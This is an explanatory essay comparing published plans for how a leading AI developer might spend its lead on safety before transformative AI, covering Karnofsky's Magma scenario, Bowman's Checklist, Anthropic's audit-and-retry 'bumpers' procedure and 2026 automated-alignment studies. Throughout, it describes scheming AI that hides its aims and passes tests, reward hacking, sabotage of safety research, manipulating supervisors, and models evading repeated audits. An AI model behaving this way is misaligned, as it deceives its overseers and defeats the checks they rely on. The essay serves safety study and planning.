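# Published plans for using an AI developer's lead before transformative AI, compared

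## What a lead is and what it can buy

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems and compete to be first with each advance. Several of these companies and some independent researchers have published plans for when such systems can do AI research themselves. Many of the plans depend on a lead, which is the calendar time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. A developer uses some of its lead by slowing, pausing or moving resources to safety work while its rivals catch up.

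The plans concern transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, most likely by automating research. The main worry behind them is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. A misaligned system is scheming if it hides its aims so that it can pursue them later. Scheming is especially hard to rule out because such a system may behave well in every test.

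A handoff is a developer's deliberate decision to let AI systems run further AI development, including its safety. Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, calls this "deferring" in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* and includes making strategic decisions and handling outside dangers, such as a rival's unsafe system. A handoff can concern trust, decisions or both. *Types of Handoff to AIs* illustrates a handoff of decisions with a child king who leaves the kingdom to his vizier. The king still has legal authority, but an outsider who wants to predict the kingdom's next war has to understand the vizier.

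Before a handoff or any other risky use, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Gathering the evidence takes time, and the safety measures may make the system slower or more expensive to run. The extra time, money or lost performance is called the safety tax. A developer with a lead can accept some of this tax without falling behind.

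### Why the critical period may be short

The critical period runs from when AI greatly speeds up AI research until there are AI systems that humans can't oversee. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could shorten this period. AI systems that do research enlarge a developer's research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The developer can use the new systems almost immediately because better software doesn't require building a new factory.

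Chan and colleagues estimate that the AI workforce could equal about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the number of tokens (word fragments) OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 a model produces on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. AI already does some of this work. The paper cites Anthropic's own count, which shows that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, to August 2026.

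How fast the loop would run depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper models the growth of software quality, A, as dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Under full automation the AI itself supplies the labour, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

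Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, from which nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress then runs more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

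These figures are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for λ/β reaches below 1, where acceleration would die away. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which may exaggerate what software contributed, but most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which tends to understate it. The formula leaves out shortages of data and of compute (the chips and computing time that AI needs), tasks that resist automation, and training runs, which can last three months or more. So the evidence supports a short critical period only as a serious possibility. Many people close to the work take that possibility seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation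 of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Shah and colleagues expect that such an acceleration would leave developers very little time to notice and respond to problems, and they conclude that AI may have to do more of the safety work itself.

### Months of lead and gaps in capability

A lead is how far ahead a developer is in time, while a capability gap is how much better its systems are at a given moment. The distinction hardly matters while progress is steady, but when progress speeds up, a lead of the same length means a larger gap.

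The formula above gives a rough size for the effect, though Chan and colleagues do not apply it to leads. If a rival follows the leader along the same curve, always six months behind, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good by this measure at today's pace, because six months contain one and a third doublings. By month 17 the leader has completed nine doublings, while the rival has completed a little over three, as the leader had at month 11. The same six-month lead now makes the leader's software about fifty times as good. Extended much further, the formula yields infinite progress in finite time, as its users acknowledge, so the conclusion that the gap grows deserves more trust than the figure of fifty.

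A modest lead could therefore matter a great deal in the critical period, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive advantage. The example also assumes that the rival speeds up on the same schedule. A rival with far fewer chips might take longer, so the lead would grow by itself, while a rival that can copy the leader's work would take less time.

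A developer also cannot be sure how long its lead is. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A rival might then never release its best system publicly.

### What a lead can buy

The simplest way to use a lead is to slow or pause capability work. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A developer that does this is far enough ahead to slow down alone and spend longer on safety without falling behind. He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though its rivals will overtake it.

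A pause uses up a month of lead every month, while a slowdown uses it up more gradually. If the rival keeps a steady pace and the leader moves at half that speed, the leader loses half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead lasts a year. But the leader's systems keep getting more capable during that year, and perhaps more dangerous.

A lead gives the developer time, but to make its systems safer the developer also has to move compute and staff to safety work. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a 2025 essay written as a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer, notes that halting capability work would free chips and working hours for alignment and control research. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, while control researchers try to build external safeguards that prevent harm even if the systems misbehave.

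AI systems could do much of this work. Safety research done mostly by AI systems is called automated safety research. The essay estimates that if AI assistance makes research ten times as fast for eight months, those months contain about six years of advances. It advises the developer to give up almost no speed until AI has made AI software research about three times as fast, partly because a month of lead produces more research once the AI labour is better. The argument works only if the labour is usable. The essay expects that developers who suddenly had powerful AI assistance would waste a lot of it, because very few people have thought hard about how to evaluate safety. It also lists sabotage of safety work by the AI systems among the risks.

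Security takes effort that could have gone into capability, but it also protects the lead. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* proposes security measures that include protective features built into chips, safeguards along the hardware supply chain, and AI monitoring of what employees do on the company's systems. Many of these need long preparation and close work with government agencies, so a developer that starts on security only when it pauses has probably started too late.

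All these uses are limited by the length of the lead. Carlsmith adds that the lead might be short if everyone races ahead, even if they do so to gain time they can later use up. Gaining more time requires rivals to slow down too, under domestic regulation or international agreements. That is limited by political will, meaning how much governments and company leaders will give up to reduce the risk. A developer can use part of its lead to show officials evidence of dangerous AI behaviour, and its own slowdown may make the warning more credible. The potential gain is large. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

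Whether a rival state would agree depends on what it believes. In Carlsmith's simple example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country rushes, you have good reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing raises the extinction risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice even without an enforced agreement. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith concedes that the example no longer holds if one government does not believe in the danger, since it may then rush regardless.

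A developer that plans a handoff also has to keep some of its lead in reserve, because the AI systems that take over must keep their successors aligned while staying ahead of less careful projects or slowing them down. Redwood Research expresses this part of the safety tax as lead time, using three months as an illustration. It tentatively guesses that after a good handoff, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. It also expects that developers won't know how much lead the systems will need, and will have to guess how much to use before the handoff and how much to leave for afterwards.

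### A six-month lead, spent and leaked

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It stops capability work for four months and puts its compute, staff and AI systems on safety research. The rival keeps going as before, so at the end of the pause the developer has two months of its lead left.

The developer's gain depends on how much AI labour speeds up the research. Four months yield a little over three years of safety research if the work goes ten times faster than normal, but only four months' worth if there is no speed-up. The two months in reserve are enough if the systems that take over need one month, but not if they need three. If the pause had begun at month 17 of the accelerating curve, the developer's software would still be almost three doublings better than the rival's when the pause ended, but the rival would close that gap in two months.

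Now suppose the rival steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, just before the pause. Once the rival can run the copy, it has the leader's present capability, and the lead falls from six months to nearly nothing. If the developer doesn't notice the theft and pauses anyway, it ends the pause about four months behind.

Publishing methods shortens the lead in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose the rival would have needed six months to find the leader's techniques, and reading the leader's papers saves it three. The lead then falls from six months to three before the developer has used any of it, and the four-month pause ends with the rival one month ahead. Employees who take what they know to a competitor have a similar effect.

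*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* treats stolen weights as probably a greater danger than stolen methods once AI is good at AI research, because a thief with the weights can use them to develop new methods beyond those the developer has already found. Weights are also easier to guard, since nobody can memorize them. The essay still recommends that the developer share its safety research with rivals, which requires separating methods that make AI safer from those that mainly make it more capable, though some will do both.

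Two questions therefore apply to every plan that relies on a lead. What does the developer use the lead for? And what must be true about security, the rival's pace and the AI systems that do the work for that use to make anyone safer?

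## Holden Karnofsky's 2022 scenario of a careful company slightly ahead

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what a careful AI company should do if it were slightly ahead of its rivals just before transformative AI. He set out the scenario most fully in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*. Later plans that start from a similar situation include Redwood Research's Plan C, in which a company uses its lead without much help from government, and Anthropic's policy on slowing down when it is ahead.

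Karnofsky wanted to know which grants would reduce AI risk, but he found this hard to judge because an action that helps under one theory of the future can do harm under another. For example, speeding up a careful company helps if the main danger is a reckless rival, but it makes things worse if the main danger is haste. He therefore used nearcasting, which means asking what one should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. The word comes from "nowcasting", as when election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today.

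Among his reasons for nearcasting, Karnofsky argued that advance thinking is worth the most if transformative AI comes soon, because people will then have the least time to react. Repeating the exercise every few years also gives some feedback, since one can see how the advice changes as the world does. He conceded that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected parts of any nearcast to look silly later. One reader objected to the name, arguing that nowcasters have a record of successful forecasts and nearcasters have none. The objection seems fair, since a nearcast can show what a strategy depends on but is weak evidence about whether the strategy would work.

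### Magma and its lead

Karnofsky calls the company Magma, a name he took from Ajeya Cotra. Her earlier analysis argued that the training methods of the time carried a major risk of AI takeover unless developers took special measures. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It would train the system on a very wide range of tasks and reward it when people approve of what it has done.

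In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has more than six months but less than two years to take extra safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. He assumes this range rather than deriving it from evidence. Magma might have this time because it has better algorithms, more money or more talent than its competitors, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Only the first three advantages would give it a lead in the strict sense. If its rivals are level with it but equally careful, Magma can delay for just as long, but only until one of them decides to be less careful.

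Karnofsky adds an imaginary monitoring body, IAIA (International AI Agency), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It tracks every project that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It relies mainly on informal legitimacy; it has attracted so much expertise that governments follow its recommendations by default.

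He also assumes that Magma and IAIA both act well and trust each other. He calls this setup "relatively rosy" and says he chose it to bring out as many strategies as he could. Without that trust, Magma would be limited to what it could do alone.

### The deployment dilemma

Magma can cause a catastrophe by deploying its AI systems. They may be misaligned without Magma knowing, and may take control from humans once they find a way. Karnofsky calls this action risk. But if Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy similar systems instead, which he calls inaction risk. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield, where everyone wants to be in front and a single mine endangers all the runners.

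Whether Magma should deploy now or wait depends partly on how likely a less careful rival is to deploy first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Magma's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Magma deploys it today and a 4% chance after six more months of safety work, while the rival's system has a 50% chance. If there is a 5% chance that the rival deploys during those six months, the total risk of waiting is about 6% (5% of 50%, plus 95% of 4%), so Magma should wait. If the rival's chance of deploying is 20%, the risk of waiting rises to about 13%, and Magma does better to deploy now. The two options are equally risky when the rival has about a 13% chance of deploying first. A longer lead lowers that chance, which makes waiting more likely to be the safer choice.

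This sum assumes that the rival can do no harm once Magma has deployed a safe system. Karnofsky does not assume this, and much of his scenario concerns how Magma might stop the rival from doing harm.

Karnofsky accepts that Magma, the company in his scenario, might have to deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe because others are about to deploy something worse. He treats this as a last resort. He wants Magma to set a high bar for such a deployment because a company is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

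### Before Magma trusts its systems

Magma uses its extra months mainly to make its systems both transformative and reliably aligned. Karnofsky expects a lot from putting unusual effort into methods that researchers already knew in 2022, and he does not count on a breakthrough.

Magma first tries to make its training feedback accurate. If a system can score better by deceiving the people who judge it, training will teach it to deceive them. Magma can reduce this danger by breaking tasks into parts that people can check, or by having AI systems criticise each other's answers. It can also train "watchdog" systems to argue that another system is dangerous. People then examine a random sample of these arguments in depth, and training rewards the watchdogs for the arguments found to be sound.

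In adversarial training, Magma looks for situations where a system misbehaves and trains it to behave better in them. Some of the most important situations, such as a real opportunity to seize power, are hard to stage, so Magma may have to simulate them inside the model. Magma might also train systems on their own internal states, for example by penalising signs of dishonesty. Karnofsky warns that this could teach a system to disguise those states, though a system of roughly human ability might not be able to.

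Magma then tests its systems, a step Karnofsky considers very easy to get wrong. He thinks the outlook is much better if the systems pass the key safety tests on the first attempt. A system that fails and then passes after more training may have become safer or may only have learned what the testers look for.

Magma holds back deployment of a system until it is confident in that system. Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" alignment because he expects each new level of capability to bring its own alignment problems. Magma therefore decides whether to deploy one system in one setting, and must decide again for the next system.

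Meanwhile, Magma strengthens its security to stop outsiders from stealing its models and to contain models it does not yet trust. It produces evidence of how large the risk is, such as demonstrations of AI systems exploiting security holes or manipulating their supervisors, and shares this with other developers. It also seeks deals with competitors, up to and including mergers. A competitor that owns shares in Magma gains less by overtaking it. In 2022 the companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter most, so Karnofsky expects such deals to become easier once Magma is visibly ahead.

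IAIA tries to get other developers to behave as Magma does. It can endorse careful companies, which helps them recruit, and companies that rent out computing power might favour them. It can also recommend penalties for companies that refuse audits. Both organisations share information selectively. They might give a finding that helps with both safety and capability to cautious developers without publishing it, although Karnofsky leaves open how they would decide who counts as cautious.

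### After Magma has a system it trusts

Once Magma has a powerful, aligned system, the main danger comes from other actors. Magma uses the system for more alignment research, including on how to align its more capable successors, and shares the resulting methods with IAIA and other developers. IAIA could then require any comparable system to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best available methods.

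Magma also sells or gives away tools that find and repair security holes before misaligned systems can exploit them. Its AI products reduce the earnings of less careful developers by competing with theirs, and would also compete with any misaligned system trying to gain money and influence. Other copies of its AI search for signs of misaligned systems at work. IAIA can use aligned AI to check whether developers are keeping to agreements, and Magma's products could be available only to countries that let IAIA inspect their AI projects.

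Magma keeps making its systems more capable during this period, so that the most capable systems in the world remain safe ones. Karnofsky hopes this advantage will reinforce itself, as people trust the safe systems and deploy them widely, and the resulting money and research keep their developers ahead. Magma first gives up time for safety and then tries to extend its lead. This is riskier than simply delaying, because Magma has to keep aligning new, stronger systems for as long as the contest lasts.

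Karnofsky names several ways the hope could fail. Alignment methods may stop working as systems improve. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even though safe ones have several times the resources. Less careful developers may invest more and pull ahead. In any of these cases, he thinks IAIA might have to recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development worldwide, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. He warns that a clumsy approach to a government could convince it to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do.

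If all this works, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI becomes very low, and the main worry is that people will use aligned AI to seize power. Karnofsky says much less about this risk. He suggests that if several groups were close to permanent dominance, Magma might help a beneficial coalition win, or IAIA might instead broker a compromise.

Two researchers who later extended the scenario estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. These are personal judgements, but even the higher estimate implies a 44% chance of catastrophe for a careful company with a lead of this size.

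### Success without dignity, and the playbook

Karnofsky's success stories depend on Magma and IAIA making many good choices. In 2023 he argued that the world might avoid an AI takeover even without those choices, which he called "success without dignity". He put the chance above 10% even if the field working on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grew and produced no surprising insights.

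Karnofsky argues that the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. They would have learned a great deal about human concepts, so training might lead them to do what their supervisors want rather than whatever earns the most reward. If aligning them also took few resources, aligned systems would soon outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or improve computer security enough to contain even very capable systems.

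Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI might pass human ability too quickly for there to be a useful period at roughly human level, human-level ability might bring ambitious misaligned aims with it, or a few misaligned systems might be able to overwhelm many aligned ones. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely. The chance that all three are wrong could still be low. If each had an independent 40% probability of being true, that chance would be only about 22%.

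Later that year he offered what he called a playbook in place of a plan. It consists of four kinds of intervention, any of which could improve the odds even if the others went badly:

- **Alignment research**, where the greatest success would be a cheap method that still works for systems far beyond human ability.
- **Standards and monitoring**, which would make it costly for a company to build or release systems that it cannot show to be safe.
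- **A successful but careful AI project**, meaning a company that is competitive in capability and much more concerned about alignment than its peers.
- **Information security**, good enough to make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable even for a state.

The lead matters most for the careful project, one of the four interventions Karnofsky discussed. He thought a lead of several months could allow huge amounts of automated alignment research. If that research proved impossible, the project could use the same AI labour to demonstrate the risk to others. He also called this intervention the trickiest of the four and the one with the greatest potential for harm.

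Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky quotes on standards, explains why such measures may gain only months. If the effective computing power that goes into AI grows fourfold each year, a developer with one sixteenth of the leader's resources reaches the leader's present level in two years, or sooner if growth accelerates. A rule that binds most developers therefore only delays the danger from the rest. Shulman thinks the delay is still worthwhile, since three, six or twelve extra months might be enough to make alignment work.

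### Objections from readers

One reader of the playbook doubted that a careful company, which would have to work on capability to stay ahead, would recognise when to move its resources to safety. The reader also objected that every company could tell itself it was the careful one. Karnofsky concedes much of this. He writes that until AI is existentially dangerous, there is always an argument for moving fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and that he knows no failsafe way to judge whether a company's leaders deserve trust. But he thinks outsiders can judge well enough for some companies to be worth helping.

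Other readers objected to his personal interest. His wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. He had disclosed this and asked readers not to infer his views on particular companies from it. One commenter replied that the size of the family's stake mattered, because a fortune in the tens of billions could bias anyone's judgement. Karnofsky answered that he had not meant to deny that the conflict might affect his views. He added to the text that his wife owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but declined to give the amount.

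A commenter on *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* questioned whether companies face any real pressure to race. On this view, leading developers have no clear idea of what they would do with great power, so they have little reason to think they would use it better than their rivals, and small incentives might be enough to slow them all down. Karnofsky instead wrote in the playbook that most people who push AI forward don't believe in existential risk or don't care about it, so they would not slow down if those who do care held back. He made a version of this argument again in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, when he worked at Anthropic and denied that the race is a coordination failure. If he is right, a company can't count on rivals to match its caution, and how long it can delay depends on its technical lead.

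### What has changed since 2022

Karnofsky was optimistic about luck partly because of how developers trained their models in 2022. The most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. He thought this was favourable because it gave a model few opportunities to gain reward by deceiving its judges. Rewarding a model for the outcome of a long task was still unwieldy, and he considered it more dangerous. As he guessed they would, developers now do much more of it, on tasks such as software engineering, and often score the results automatically. This has weakened one of his reasons for hope.

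He also listed additions that might make the models of the time transformative: greater scale, much longer memory, and the ability to handle images and to delegate work to copies of themselves. Leading systems now commonly have all of these. His assumption that people can say very little about what happens inside a model is partly out of date, although researchers still cannot inspect a model well enough to rule out scheming.

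The scenario is less realistic about the pace of change. Magma goes from a world much like that of 2022 to transformative AI in about a year and faces a single major decision about deployment. Karnofsky chose this because it was easier to picture, and said he expected the real transition to be somewhat slower. Judging by Anthropic's count of its own AI-led work, AI has taken over research gradually, while companies release one slightly better model after another. A company in Magma's position therefore has to decide at each release whether this is the one worth delaying, which makes knowing when to stop harder than it was in the scenario.

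## Sam Bowman's checklist: have early AI systems do the safety research

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024. It lists what he thinks Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Anthropic let him share it, but it is his own view, not company policy. He warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

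Like Karnofsky, Bowman plans for a world much like today's. He assumes that transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over any job people can do remotely, will probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all. Such AI could speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within a few months or years. In that interval, while AI systems are about as capable as human experts, Bowman wants developers to have these systems do most of the research on how to align their far more capable successors.

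### The three periods

Bowman sorts his goals into three chapters by how capable the developer's best models are. He ties the chapters loosely to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which match stronger protections to more dangerous models. The first chapter has nineteen goals, the second has six and the third has none.

The first chapter, preparation, covers the time before transformative AI. Perhaps the top priority is staying close to the frontier, within safety limits that Bowman says may be very demanding. A developer's safety research depends on access to the newest technology, so a developer that runs short of compute, botches a major training run or misses an important new method loses most of its chance to contribute.

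The developer must also largely work out how to align the first transformative systems. Bowman accepts imperfect alignment because the developer won't trust these systems with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He wants methods that are practical enough for public products, because a system that needs constant expert supervision would earn the company too little. The developer also adds external safeguards such as automated monitoring.

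Much of the other preparation involves gathering evidence about safety. The developer drafts safety cases in advance and uses them to guide its research. Support for them could come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or from experts' attempts to defeat the safeguards. The developer builds tests for dangerous capabilities one level ahead of its models, because a good test takes many tries to develop. It also forecasts when each risk will appear. An internal team challenges the developer's safety claims, and the board signs off on major decisions. Bowman would like the developer to defer to widely trusted outside organisations once they exist.

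He also proposes a "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic's policy passes if a rival that copied it and put a sceptic in charge of it would still behave safely, or at least fail in an obvious way.

Bowman wants the first transformative systems secured against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. He also wants the company to start protecting its research methods, if only as practice for the second chapter. The remaining goals include giving policymakers clear demonstrations of new dangers, strengthening defences in the outside world, building research infrastructure that can adapt quickly, doing early work on the welfare of AI systems, and preparing for a pause.

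The second chapter, in which AI systems do the "homework", begins when the best models start to count as transformative. It may begin gradually, and it may end abruptly if AI research starts to accelerate out of control. Before it ends, the developer must have fully solved the core problems of aligning a substantially superhuman system, or reached a related goal that is almost as hard, such as corrigibility (a system's reliable acceptance of human correction). Automated researchers do most of this work, while the human staff follow it closely enough to judge the result.

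During this chapter, the developer's security must become strong enough to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. That probably requires air gaps (physical separation from outside networks), which would restrict most researchers' work. The developer tests its models almost constantly, because even a small advance could create a new risk. It releases dangerous systems to the public only if it is very confident in its safeguards, and may otherwise limit them to vetted partners. Bowman's last two goals are to make AI welfare a major priority and to build tools that help institutions make high-stakes decisions.

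In the third chapter, the best models are broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no goals for this chapter because he hopes none will be left. He warns that a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from major errors. If the company still has large decisions to make, he wants it to help hand them to democratically legitimate institutions.

### A company near the front of the race

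Karnofsky gave his imaginary company Magma a lead of at least six months. Bowman assumes only that Anthropic is in the lead or close to it. He argues that a company that stays there while being demonstrably safe can raise standards across the industry by disproving the claim that this level of safety is impossible or commercially impractical.

A company in that position may have no lead, so a pause could immediately put it behind. Bowman accepts that a pause might be necessary, that nobody could promise when it would end, and that in the worst cases it could threaten the company's survival. He hopes preparation would make the damage recoverable. He doesn't estimate how long the homework will take or how much time rivals would leave for it.

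Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew a harsher conclusion in his comments on the checklist. He thinks Anthropic should either plan seriously for cases where it destroys the company by stopping, or prepare a fallback for continuing at a level of risk that no reasonable standard would allow.

### How the bumpers work

The checklist leaves open how a developer would get automated researchers it can trust. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters, proposes a procedure for this. A developer that can't reliably train a model to behave as intended can still detect a bad result and try again.

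The developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned mostly by predicting text, and fine-tunes it to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points, the developer audits the model with many methods in parallel. Some auditors look inside the model for signs of hidden aims. Others try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt the model to step out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the likely cause in the training data, the reward records or earlier versions of the model. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change the apparent cause, and train again.

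The developer repeats this until the audits find nothing. If its attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plan and explains as well as it can why alignment seems out of reach. Once a model passes, the developer releases it gradually to its own researchers and to customers, and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, the researchers go back to look for a cause.

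Anthropic has already done something similar on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model gained reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic partly fixed this by changing the fine-tuning.

The approach assumes that the cycle will end after fairly few attempts and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. The essay presents both assumptions as uncertain. The approach largely gives up on making highly confident, principled arguments for safety, because developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time.

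### Why retries need a lead

If alignment is hard, both guesses can be wrong at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and that the audits catch 90% of these and never reject an aligned one. The developer then needs about two attempts on average, and the model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model instead, the developer needs about five attempts on average, and that chance rises to 47%.

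Better audits help, but they also reject more models. If the audits in the harder case catch 99% of misaligned models, the chance that the passing model is misaligned falls to 8%, and the developer needs about nine attempts. At a month per attempt, that uses up about nine months of lead unless rivals wait too.

The actual outcome could be worse, because this calculation assumes the audits work equally well every time. According to the essay, each retry selects for models that can get past the same tests. A developer with a full set of excellent audits might be able to retry thousands of times without weakening them much, but if it has only two or three audits, a handful of retries could produce a model that evades them.

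The audits also need different blind spots. If six audits each miss 30% of misaligned models, fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand gets past all six when the misses are independent, but 30% do when every audit misses the same models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a developer that misjudges such overlaps could reach a catastrophically wrong conclusion about safety even if every piece of its evidence is correct.

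*Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that alignment may turn out to be very slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. Rivals may also affect how thoroughly a developer investigates a warning sign, since the essay advises looking into more risks, and in more depth, if there is good reason to think that others aren't taking much greater ones. Pressure from rivals can therefore weaken the audits as well as limit the number of retries.

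The procedure is meant for early systems with roughly expert ability. A substantially superhuman system might evade the audits in ways no human tester could anticipate. According to the essay, automated researchers should be able to help find better methods by the time such systems exist, so the bumpers still depend on having early AI systems do safety research, the central step of Bowman's checklist.

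### Earlier security, a longer delay and a missing step

Greenblatt had two main objections to Bowman's plan, the first about security. He thinks a developer needs protection against the best-resourced state attackers as soon as its AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. Under the checklist, the developer could run the first transformative systems with weaker protection and reach that standard only later in the second chapter. Yet Bowman expects the weights of such systems to be among the most sought-after resources in history.

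Bowman regards the weaker standard as roughly the most Anthropic could do without heavily disrupting its research and products. Greenblatt agrees that going further would be costly. For example, a company that cut its systems off from outside networks could no longer sell access to them online. He expects commercial use to shrink at that point anyway, as national security concerns grow. Greenblatt has the stronger case, since a developer can't rely on months of retries if a thief can wipe out its lead in a day.

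His other objection was that the plan has no clear end. He reads the checklist as a proposal to solve alignment perfectly and then leave the rest to government. He sees few plausible routes to a perfect solution and fears that the default next step would be to build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He would rather stop at systems about as capable as top human experts, once they are trustworthy enough for people to defer to them even on questions people can't check. He wants those systems to have more than three years before anyone needs to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive, and he wants a delay of five to ten years for the dangerous period as a whole.

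Greenblatt's version needs three years, more than a lead of a few months can provide, so it depends on the United States and its allies stopping anyone from building AI that is qualitatively smarter than humans. AI labour could make this cheaper, for instance by improving the satellite tracking of data centres, and demonstrations of the danger could make governments more willing to pay for it. One reader doubted that the US government could do this now or within five years without using the AI systems in unsafe ways. Greenblatt replied that controlled systems no smarter than humans could do the necessary research while keeping the risk moderate.

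Another reader asked Greenblatt how he would align even these systems. He replied that he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was to do huge amounts of research with the AI systems themselves. He conceded that this was a weak point but said most realistic plans have a gap at least as large.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this gap his main objection to Bowman. He compared the checklist to the business plan of the underpants gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, who collect underpants and expect a profit but can't explain the step in between. Mowshowitz thinks the world would be in a vastly better position if developers carried out the checklist. But he found no explanation of how to do the safety work or why the listed goals would be enough.

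One commenter called the comparison unserious because researchers had already published early examples of automated work, including a language model that discovered new training algorithms and an AI agent that ran interpretability experiments. Another commenter, who struggles to imagine automated alignment working, replied that such examples don't resolve the disagreement. Sceptics mostly doubt that the methods will carry over to superintelligence, and successes on early systems provide little evidence either way.

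### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two studies from 2026 test parts of the missing step. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, but their results were very different.

In the more encouraging study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score. The agents could build on each other's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or train their model to imitate a stronger one.

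Each failure had three to five safety benchmarks. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

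For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports using several different audits.

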